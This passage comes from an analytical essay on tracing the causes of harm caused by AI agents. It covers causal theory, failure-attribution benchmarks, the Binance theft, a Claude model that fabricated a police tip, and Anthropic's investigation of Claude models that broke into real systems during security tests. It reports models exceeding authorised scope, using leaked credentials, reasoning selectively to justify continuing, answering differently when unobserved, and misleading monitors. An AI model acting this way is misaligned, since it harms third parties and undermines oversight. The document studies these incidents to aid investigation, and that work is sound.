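The two accounts can also disagree even when everyone agrees on a baseline. In the noon-job story, the default action could be "do not cancel" and the default wellbeing that of a treated patient. Without the cancellation, the noon job would have stopped the delivery and left the patient just as badly off, so comparing overall outcomes shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues' account allows the analyst to hold the noon job at its actual value, and the cancellation then counts as harm. This favours their account, though Richens and colleagues also allow for path-specific harm, which isolates an action's effect along one route. An investigator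 could reach the same verdict that way, but she would have to choose the route.

Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which holding some facts fixed gives the wrong answer. An officer sees a soldier drowning and does not rescue him, and a gunman then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had rescued him, a different gunman would have killed him. On their own account, the officer did no harm because the soldier would have died either way. On the rival account, as Richens and colleagues describe it, the analyst can hold fixed the fact that the other gunman did not fire, so a rescue would have saved the soldier and the officer harmed him by doing nothing. The officer would be cleared if the default level of wellbeing were lowered until death no longer counted as harm, but so would the gunman who fired.

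I find neither case decisive, because both turn on the same device.

 

Holding a backup cause at its actual value gives the right answer about the noon job but a doubtful one about the officer, so anyone who defends this method needs a principle for when to use it.

### How far the answer depends on the modeller

A modeller can change which events count as causes by adding variables, even when nobody disputes the facts. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that both lightning and an arsonist's match were enough to start, and the same steps work for the overdetermined delivery. The modeller adds a variable B, which is 1 only if the supplier's agent drops the delivery and the hospital's agent does not cancel, and treats the delivery as lost if H or B is 1. The outcome for every combination of H and S stays the same. But if the analyst holds B at its actual value of 0 and sets H to 0, the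 vials arrive. The cancellation is now the whole cause, and the supplier's mistake is not part of any cause.

| What the model distinguishes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only whether the delivery was lost | The two actions together are the cause |
| Whether one agent, the other or both withdrew it | Each action is a cause |
| Whether the supplier's agent acted alone | Only the cancellation is a cause |
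| Whether the hospital's agent acted alone | Only the supplier's mistake is a cause |

Halpern calls this "a feature of the modified definition, not a bug". He argues that a model should include variables for how the fire started if we care how it started, and that a different question may deserve a different answer. That is a fair reply for a single investigator, but it is less reassuring when the hospital and the supplier are in dispute, since each could submit a model that clears its own agent. The best safeguard is to check what each variable represents in the world. In the noon-job story, timestamps show that the cancellation came first. In the overdetermined story, the warehouse treated the two withdrawals alike, and nothing in its records justifies putting the supplier's second.

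The right answer can be in doubt even when the facts are clear and the model is simple. Halpern describes two companies that put 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river. The same numbers fit two hospitals that order 100 and 60 extra vials from a depot. If it takes 120 extra vials to empty the depot, each order is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are the cause. If it takes 80, the larger order is the sole cause under the 2015 definition, although the smaller one was just as much a product of panic. Halpern says the right answer for 80 isn't clear, and suggests that degrees of blame may handle this case better, because the second hospital did not know how much the first would order.

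### What counts as normal

Two stories can have the same equations but require different verdicts about what caused the outcome. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, called this a "serious defect" in the definition and proposed to repair it by adding information about what is normal. A case in his 2015 paper illustrates the problem. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin, who only wants to make Bodyguard look good, then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote. Victim survives. All three versions of the definition make the antidote a cause of his survival, because an analyst can keep the poison in the cup while removing the antidote, and Victim would then die.

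The repair is to ignore imagined situations that are less normal than what happened. In the story, Assassin would not poison a cup with no antidote in it, so the analyst may not use that situation, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause. The same rule might deal with the drowning soldier, because in that story the other gunman would not hold his fire after a rescue.

But the rule could also undo the verdict on the noon job. That verdict relies on a situation in which the order is still on the list at noon, the batch is marked as expired, and the job fails to remove the order. Chockler and Halpern concede that the matching situation in the rock-throwing example, where Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses, may be unreasonable. If they exclude it, Suzy's responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2. If the analyst excludes the noon situation, the 2015 definition leaves no other to use, and the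 cancellation becomes only part of a cause. A defender could answer that scheduled jobs often fail to run, and that the morning was already not very normal because an agent had misread a stock count. That is plausible, but the verdict then depends on a judgment about how often software fails.

"Normal" can also mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen, and with AI agents the two can differ widely. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its permission prompts, so approving one without much thought is normal in the first sense. In a hospital whose policy required staff to read each request, the same approval would be a lapse, and so not normal in the second sense.

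### When agents behave randomly

The equations are deterministic, but an agent given the same input twice may act differently. Suppose the supplier's agent drops the delivery in 30% of repeated tests on the same batch record. The hospital's agent cancelled at nine, so the supplier's agent never had to decide, and there is no record of what it would have done.

According to Chockler and Halpern, we can assign probabilities to the background conditions and work out the answer for each. In the simple model, which has no variables for which agent stopped the delivery first, there is a 70% chance that the cancellation was critical, giving it a score of 1. There is a 30% chance that the supplier's agent would also have stopped the delivery, giving the cancellation a score of 1/2. Its expected score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85. In the more detailed model, the cancellation is a cause in either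 case. If a missed treatment counts as a loss of 1 and the default action is not to cancel, the expected harm, as Richens and colleagues define it, is 0.7.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 30% comes from other runs. Re-running an agent shows how often it does something, but not what it would have done on a particular occasion when it never had to choose. The same limit applies when people try to find the failing step in a trace by changing a step and running the agent again.

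### What people pick out as the cause

Defenders of these accounts can point out that ordinary judgments of cause also depend on norms, as Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested such judgments with a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks bank accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. In explaining their ratings, they cited a broken norm in 18% of responses and intention and foreseeability in 26%.

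In a second experiment, some participants read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts. They rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. But when the researchers asked how likely the loss would have been without each of them, the answers for the two did not differ significantly. Participants evidently gave more weight to whoever had chosen the harmful means, rather than applying only the but-for test.

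Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, and participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI even when both did the same thing. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but not the AI's. These results come from short fictional stories about one kind of crime, so the exact ratings matter little. The pattern is still a warning for investigators, because an agent that chooses its own means will tend to draw attention that might otherwise go to the people who set its permissions.

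### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. Binance's incident report, as described by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack* (2026) and by Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out a sequence of steps:

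1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.
2. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through several interviews with a company that did not exist. He then downloaded a coding test containing malware.
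3. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes, and were still taking other currencies nearly four hours after the first theft.

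Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that only the use of the victim's own AI was new. He listed the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. He called these steps classic and said that "none of it required a model."

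Segal may well be right about what was new, but the new step may not have been necessary. The AI tool is a but-for cause only if the attackers could not have reached the two developers' systems without it. If they had another way in, the tool is like Suzy's rock, an actual cause even though a backup would have led to the same harm. The fake interview may not have been necessary either. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and attackers that persistent might have found another engineer if this one had turned them down.

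The permissions are a stronger candidate for a necessary step, though they are nothing new. In late November, Binance's co-chief executive Yi He said the theft might be linked to overly broad access rights that the company had granted while introducing its internal AI tools. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports her statement and adds that the final technical cause had not yet been established. If she is right, narrower rights might have stopped this attack and others that began with a different engineer or lure.

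Whether an event was novel or necessary does not directly determine who is responsible for the harm. The thieves intended the theft, whichever of their steps were necessary. Binance apologised and promised to cover its customers' losses before anyone had established the technical cause. The engineer's download may have been necessary, but he was doing what coding interviews normally ask of applicants. Segal points out that running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted after use, would have defeated that part of the attack even if the engineer had suspected nothing. After the theft, Binance tested its staff with simulated phishing and warned the seven who failed that they could lose their jobs if they failed again. That puts pressure on the people whom attackers deceive, although the company was responsible for setting the access rights that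 Yi He described.

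## How well can the step that went wrong be found afterwards?

The causal verdicts on the hospital's delivery were based on known facts. A real investigator has to establish the facts, usually from the trace, which may not include the one that matters. Suppose the ordering agent left four entries: it requested the stock count, received the figure 40, wrote that stock was sufficient, and cancelled the delivery. None of the entries contains the word "boxes", so an investigator has to infer the misreading. One who didn't know how much of the antibiotic the hospital uses might think the cancellation was reasonable.

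### Gaps in the record

When several agents work together, the grounds for a decision are scattered across their separate inputs, which may include role instructions, part of the earlier conversation and tool results. Many logs keep only the agents' outputs, so they show the order of the messages but not whether an agent ignored a warning or never received it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failed runs with such logs and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably tell what had gone wrong.

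Agents also pass on instructions in ordinary prose, which can leave it unclear who was supposed to do what. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a planning agent noted a limit of a five-minute walk at step 14, a browsing agent overlooked it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. Even with the whole log, they consider it unclear whether the planner failed to pass the limit on properly or the browsing agent neglected it.

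Tools may do little to help find the step that went wrong. If the stock system returns "40" and stores no unit, there is nothing to check the agent's reading against. Running the task again may not reproduce the failure, because agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another.

The original mistake also becomes harder to find as later steps build on it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact, misrouted message or wrong tool call can spread through later rounds of a conversation until the resulting failures hide where they began.

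### The false tip in Philadelphia

Sometimes nobody looks at the trace for months, because the harm surfaces late or in another organisation. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as if it might have information about a case. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that it invented an eyewitness account.

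Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police had not known about the tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the records of their unsolved murder website, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

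Detection lag, the time between a harmful action and its discovery, was 81 days for the police and somewhat shorter for Anthropic, which must have found the tip before reporting it. The case was not a hard puzzle, but the evidence was split between two parties that had no reason to ask each other for it. The police had the tip but apparently no sign that a machine had written it. Anthropic had the transcript but would have had to notice one web form among a great many actions.

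The lack of damage probably lengthened the delay. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. If the tip had sent detectives to the wrong person's door, somebody would have complained, and the police might have traced the tip sooner. But serious incidents can stay hidden too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a January break-in only in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

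### Two definitions of the failing step

Failure attribution means identifying which agent and which step in the trace made a task fail. Researchers use two definitions of that step, which can lead to different answers for the same trace.

Both treat a trace as a numbered series of steps, with one agent acting at each. Let Z be 1 if the task failed and 0 if it succeeded. The more common definition, which Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state formally, imagines correcting the action at step i and letting the run continue from there. If the corrected run ends with Z = 0, step i is a decisive error. A trace may contain several, so the definition selects the earliest:

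i* = the smallest i such that correcting step i gives Z = 0

Chen and colleagues look instead for the point of no return:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t gives Z = 1

We assume that the supplier's agent always reassigns cancelled goods immediately, and that the hospital then cannot get them back in time.

| Step in the hospital's trace | Would correcting it have saved the delivery? | Could the delivery still arrive after it? |
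|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the figure 40 | There is no error to correct | Yes |
| The agent takes 40 to mean boxes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent cancels the delivery | Yes | No |

The earliest decisive error is the misreading. The point of no return is the cancellation, because until then the agent could have checked the count again. The hospital can learn from these that the stock record needs a unit and that a last check belongs just before a cancellation.

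The decisive-error definition applies the but-for test to one step at a time, so it has the same trouble with overdetermination. If the supplier's agent had also dropped the delivery that morning, correcting the misreading would not have saved the delivery, and the trace would contain no decisive error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, extend the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one example, several agents had to find the character missing from a program in the language Unlambda. One agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, another passed them on without checking at step 9, and a third made up a solution at step 12. The method rated correcting step 8 or step 9 as insufficient and selected step 12.

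The scoring behind that choice depends on the order of events, though the choice itself seems reasonable. The method corrects the steps one by one from the start, keeps each correction in place, and credits each step with the improvement it adds. For the delivery that two agents stopped independently, correcting the earlier action would not help, because the later one would still stop the delivery. Only the second correction would improve the outcome, so the whole failure would fall on whichever agent acted second.

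The point of no return depends on which continuations count as feasible. If every possible continuation counts, an agent answering a question could catch its mistake at any moment before it submits the answer, so failure would become inevitable only at the end. Chen and colleagues avoid this by attributing the failure to a later component if its job was to catch the error and it missed it. In a hospital where a pharmacist must approve every cancellation, this rule would make her approval the failing step. That would be harsh, because few of the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts refused a plainly dangerous command.

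Under both definitions, the failing step must be in the trace. This excludes the manager's decision to let the agent cancel without approval, the missing unit in the stock system, and Anthropic's decision to run its test on live web pages, because none of these is a step that an agent took. Software that always found the failing step would still miss causes that an organisation could fix more easily than the way a model reads a number.

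### The Who&When benchmark

In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced automated failure attribution as a research task, along with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 traces of failed runs. Of these, 126, averaging about nine steps, come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task. The other 58, which run from 5 to 130 steps, come mainly from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with a fixed team. The agents had to answer research questions and find information on the web, and each question had a known answer. After several rounds of discussion, experts agreed on the responsible agent, the decisive step and an explanation for every trace.

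The early scores were poor. Chen and colleagues report that a model that read the entire log at once named the right agent in 51.1% to 54.3% of cases and the right step in 12.5% to 13.5%. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing a step at random was right 15.1% of the time on the short CaptainAgent traces and 4.6% of the time on the longer ones. In the same paper's tests, GPT-4o did no better than random choice when it read the whole log without knowing the right answer to the task.

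Naming the agent at fault is easier than finding the step, because a team has only a few agents, but it is also less useful. The pharmacy manager has only one ordering agent, so being told that it was at fault would not help her much.

### The results of 2026

The methods published in 2026 differ mainly in how they narrow down which step went wrong. Zhu and colleagues' StepFinder scores every step with a small neural network, which they trained on about 4,200 failed runs that a language model wrote for the purpose. CHIEF, from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, divides the trace into subtasks, has a model describe what success at each subtask would have been, and works backwards from the subtasks that fell short. It does not count a mistake as the cause of the failure if the agents later corrected it.

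EMFA, a method from Liao and colleagues, works back from the step where the failure became visible to the earlier steps that supplied the information used there. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a model then judges whether a minimal repair to each would have made the run succeed. Without the search for loops, accuracy on the short traces fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

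In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted current models to find the mistake. The table shows the share of traces in which each method named the exact step that went wrong.

| Method | How it tests a suspected step | Short traces | Longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, Zhu and colleagues | It does not | 15.1% | 4.6% |
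| GPT-4o with a prompt, Zhu and colleagues | It only reads the log | 12–20% | 3–7% |
| StepFinder, Zhu and colleagues | A trained network scores it | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| CHIEF, Wang and colleagues | A model reasons about a correction | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| DCFA, Wang and colleagues | A model simulates a corrected run | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| EMFA, Liao and colleagues | A model judges a repair | 50.0% | 32.8% |
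| Best current models with a prompt, Zheng and colleagues | They only read the log | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The best methods find the right step in about half of the short traces and in a third or slightly more of the longer ones. The table doesn't show which method is best, because the methods weren't tested under the same conditions. DCFA was given the correct answer to each task, but EMFA wasn't. CHIEF's 52.0% probably also relied on the answers, since Liao and colleagues list it at 45.6% without them. DCFA's two figures come from different models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. The figures in the last row also come from different models, because GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short traces and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the longer ones.

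The samples are also small. EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the longer traces is 3.45 percentage points, or two traces out of 58. The 39.3% for Opus 4.8 cannot come from all 58 traces, because no whole number of them gives that percentage, but 11 out of 28 would fit. With a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

Even so, the difference between old and new models is too large to dismiss. GPT-4o was close to guessing, while models from 2026 match the elaborate methods with only a prompt. On the longer traces, Zheng and colleagues report 25% to 39% for the closed models and at most 11% for much smaller open ones, although they describe the closed models as only modestly better. Much of the progress on this benchmark may have come from better models.

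Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick the failing step from a small model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a trace. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the short traces, while the model's own answers were right on at most 14.3%. Their main conclusion is that the model encodes information about the failing step that it does not put into its answer. Some of the gap may instead arise because a classifier trained on labelled traces can also learn where in a trace the labelled errors tend to fall. Using position can improve accuracy, as it does for StepFinder, which deliberately favours early steps and is almost three points less accurate on both sets without that preference.

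### Reading a log and re-running the system

Both definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, but hardly any of these methods test this. In EMFA and CHIEF, a language model judges a correction. In DCFA, a model writes a corrected trace and predicts its outcome, and the software compares that prediction with the right answer. None of the three reruns the agents. Liao and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the labelling of Who&When, where the experts also relied on judgment. A high score therefore shows that a method agrees with the experts, but nobody has confirmed by experiment that correcting the chosen step would have made the run succeed.

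Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the programming agent SWE-Agent. They recorded each agent's full input as well as its output, and kept the systems in working order so that others could restart them. One of their methods picks suspected steps from the log, then restarts the system at a suspected step and checks what changes. It found the step that went wrong in 33.3% of cases, compared with 30.3% for the same approach without re-running.

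Three points is a small gain for the extra work, but their re-runs replayed only single steps, and more thorough experiments might achieve more. Investigators of real incidents have also found repeated re-running, or resampling, useful. FAMAS, a method from 2025, repeats the whole task many times and looks for steps that tend to accompany failure. This takes a lot of computation, and it identifies steps that make failure more likely in general, which may not include the one that caused the failure being investigated.

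A more complete record made a much bigger difference. When Chen and colleagues hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their log-reading method, its accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. An organisation choosing between cleverer analysis and better logging would do well to improve its logging first.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. When the mistake was in the first third of a trace, the log-reading method found it 8% of the time, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a wrong assumption may cause no visible problem until a later step fails, while a late mistake often leaves a visible contradiction right next to it. The hospital's misreading was an early mistake of this kind, because the figure 40 looked fine until the shelf was empty.

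### What the scores mean

Experts don't fully agree on the answers either. Before discussing their labels, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A method marked wrong has therefore sometimes chosen a step that a competent expert also preferred. And if a fifth of the Who&When logs do lack the necessary information, even a perfect reader would have to guess on about 39 of the 184.

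Scoring only one step per trace adds to the problem. Correcting any one of several steps may have been enough to save the run, yet a method that finds the second decisive error gets no credit, even though an engineer could fix the system there just as well. Checking whether the labelled step appears in a shortlist is a fairer test and closer to how a person would use such a tool. When Zhu and colleagues tuned StepFinder for this purpose, its top three choices included the labelled step in 64.8% of the short traces and 35.1% of the longer ones. A shortlist saves an investigator some reading on a nine-step trace and would save far more on one of 130 steps, but on the longer traces it would miss the labelled step about two times in three.

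The test data are also ageing. CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent all date from 2024, and the models behind the Who&When traces can be no newer than 2025. The best agents can now finish tasks that take a person a week, which probably involve far more steps than the longest trace in the benchmark. They may also make fewer crude mistakes, leaving failures that are harder to explain. The scores therefore don't measure how well a current model would diagnose a current agent.

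A more basic limitation is that every trace comes from a run already known to have failed, because the research questions have known answers and the programming tasks have tests. Knowing the right answer also makes the faulty step easier to find. Without it, the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' re-running method fell from 33.3% to 27.6%. Many agents do work that has no such answers or tests. Reid and colleagues give the examples of law, where only a qualified practitioner can assess the work, and long-range planning, where nothing shows whether a plan was the best one available.

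The Philadelphia tip is a hard case for all of these methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to make up a task for a web page and carry it out, and it did. The run was a success if judged only on whether it completed the task, so software that searches failed runs for their decisive error would not have examined it.

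## What did investigators find when Claude models broke into real systems?

Anthropic discovered the 2026 break-ins by searching old transcripts, much as it had discovered the Philadelphia tip. None of the affected organisations had noticed anything. The investigation is the best-documented attempt so far to establish why an agent did harm, mainly because Anthropic published one explanation in July, replaced much of it in September, and described the experiments that led to the revision.

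### The four break-ins

All four happened in security tests built by the same outside firm, Irregular. In these tests, called capture the flag, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a computer to retrieve hidden data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The prompts also didn't limit where a model could look for the data. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, because the company wanted to measure everything they could do.

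Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models on 21 July. It went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, then a fourth in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it | The session timed out |
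| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It took a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, then copied and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| An internal research model | It lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, went looking for it, and broke into an unrelated system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It made its own target unreachable by mistake, then broke into somebody else's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of text |

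Mythos 5 meant its package for the fictional company in the exercise, but one of the 15 systems that installed it belonged to a real security company, which checks new packages for malware by running them. That company's scanner leaked its own credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. The scanner's check was a but-for cause of the break-in, although a security company ought to check for malware. Mythos 5 didn't know the company existed when it published the package, but the harm was not all accidental, since the model went on to use the credentials once it had them.

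### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had been misinformed. Their task was to attack systems in an exercise, and they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were part of it. Anthropic said the lengths Mythos 5 went to still fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models it had identified by then, stopped on its own after recognising a real company.

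A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) took a position in between. The company now blamed both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, and added that the test set-up had contributed to the models' behavior.

The full assessment followed on 9 September and attributed much more of the problem to the models themselves. Anthropic described two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when that could cause harm. The company also admitted that it should not have made strong claims in July about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

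The July explanation depended on two claims. The first was that the models really believed, from the evidence they had, that the internet was a simulation. The second was that this mistake caused the attacks, so a model that knew its target was real would have left it alone. The research model's decision to stop seemed to support the second claim, but that was only one run. Anthropic's later experiments tested both claims.

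### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. Early on, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

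To test whether the model could have recognised the signs, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real for three actions, about 1% of the total. It described the outputs as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address whether they were real for 27%.

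The difference between 79% and 1% somewhat exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a question that Mythos 5 didn't have to address. They also hadn't read a prompt saying there was no internet access, which gave a model that had read it some reason to be sceptical. Anthropic had pointed out in July that a good test contains realistic details.

Scepticism should weaken as evidence builds up, though. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 1,000 to 1 against a real connection, and each output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Ten independent outputs would bring the odds to about even, and twenty would make them roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour. Outputs in a simulation would not be independent, because a designer who built one convincing website probably built others, so the odds should still have moved towards a real connection, but more slowly.

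Mythos 5's answers moved the other way. The researchers paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to around 15% by action 250 and was near zero by the time the model published the package. It then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the transcript to save space, which is hard to explain by new evidence about the internet.

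The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. When the question came as a private note that the operators would not see, 27% of answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 13% otherwise. When the model admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7% of cases.

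In one such exchange, Mythos 5 first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% when challenged. The act-or-check rule would have called for a check even at the lower figure, because a stranger's systems were at stake. After reaching the real internet, the model never systematically tested whether that internet was real.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

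A model can misread evidence but act for some other reason. To test whether Mythos 5's stated belief caused its actions, Anthropic used a method called resampling. The researchers cut the transcript at a chosen action, edited what the model had just read, and let it continue for several turns while another Claude model simulated the tools' replies. A language model then graded whether Mythos 5 had gone ahead with the action. By repeating this with different edits, the researchers could see which changes in the evidence affected what it did.

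Investigators edited the evidence at two points: action 58, when Mythos 5 was only exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At action 67, adding hints that the target was real raised the share of re-runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%, but should have dropped sharply if the attack had depended entirely on the mistaken belief that the target wasn't real. In one re-run, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

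An added line worked much better by stating more bluntly that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation or a replica. With that line, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

So the July explanation was partly right. The model stopped its original plan when it was certain the target was real, but not when it only strongly suspected so. It acted as if any remaining chance of a simulation allowed it to continue. An agent that gave weight to the harm would have needed strong evidence that the target was simulated before attacking it.

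The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The reminder's effect depended on how recently the model had read it.

| Where the reminder came | Re-runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

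Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. In July the company had suggested that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said clearly what was in scope. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because an instruction that loses more than half its effect in three turns may not last for 1,800. But the researchers inserted the reminder after the model had already formed its plan. The experiment doesn't test whether a limit stated at the start might have prevented the plan.

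### What stopped the other models

Opus 4.7 did not think it was in a simulation. When the researchers asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised, reasoning that the company's site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When they asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

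Telling such a model that its target is real should make no difference, and resampling confirmed this.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing that the business was years old | It engaged the company's system in 67% of re-runs, against 69% with no change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | It engaged the system in 23%, nearly always only to read |
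| Opus 4.7 | A note to the model forbidding access | It never engaged the system |
| Research model | A fictitious company's name in place of the real one | It never backed off, against 5.5% with no change |
| Research model | Reasoning that began by stating that the target was real | It always backed off |

The three incidents looked alike from outside and came from the same misconfiguration, but the models lacked different information. Mythos 5 needed proof that the internet was real, while Opus 4.7 had already recognized that and needed to be told it had no permission. An investigator who found the right warning for one model could easily have recommended it for the other, where it would not have helped.

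The research model's 5.5% stopping rate undermines the reassurance Anthropic took in July. When the researchers re-ran the model for up to ten actions from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped in only about one re-run in 18. It might still have stopped later. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions and 82% within 300. But if a model that carried on once would nearly always carry on again, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

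In another experiment, the research model's instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. This option had a large effect. The model quit in every re-run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When re-runs started from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit in 40% of them within ten turns.

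After making its target unreachable, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit on its own with a command that should have ended the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic did not resample that transcript, so nobody has tested what a working command would have changed, but the run would probably have ended before the model reached anyone else's machine.

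### How far to trust these methods

Reading a model's reasoning is the quickest method, but it misled Anthropic in July. Models do not write down everything that affects their actions, and what they write may be wrong. Written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. With the reasoning hidden, the monitor flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning does not work in every case. The monitor flagged the research model's transcript only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

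Follow-up questions can bring out things a model did not mention at the time, but the wording affects the answer. Asking "What's going on?" often produced a different account than asking directly about the internet.

The researchers also looked in the models' internal activations for signs of what the models believed. One of their tools turns activations into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the description contained some indication that the environment was real. These descriptions can include false details, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

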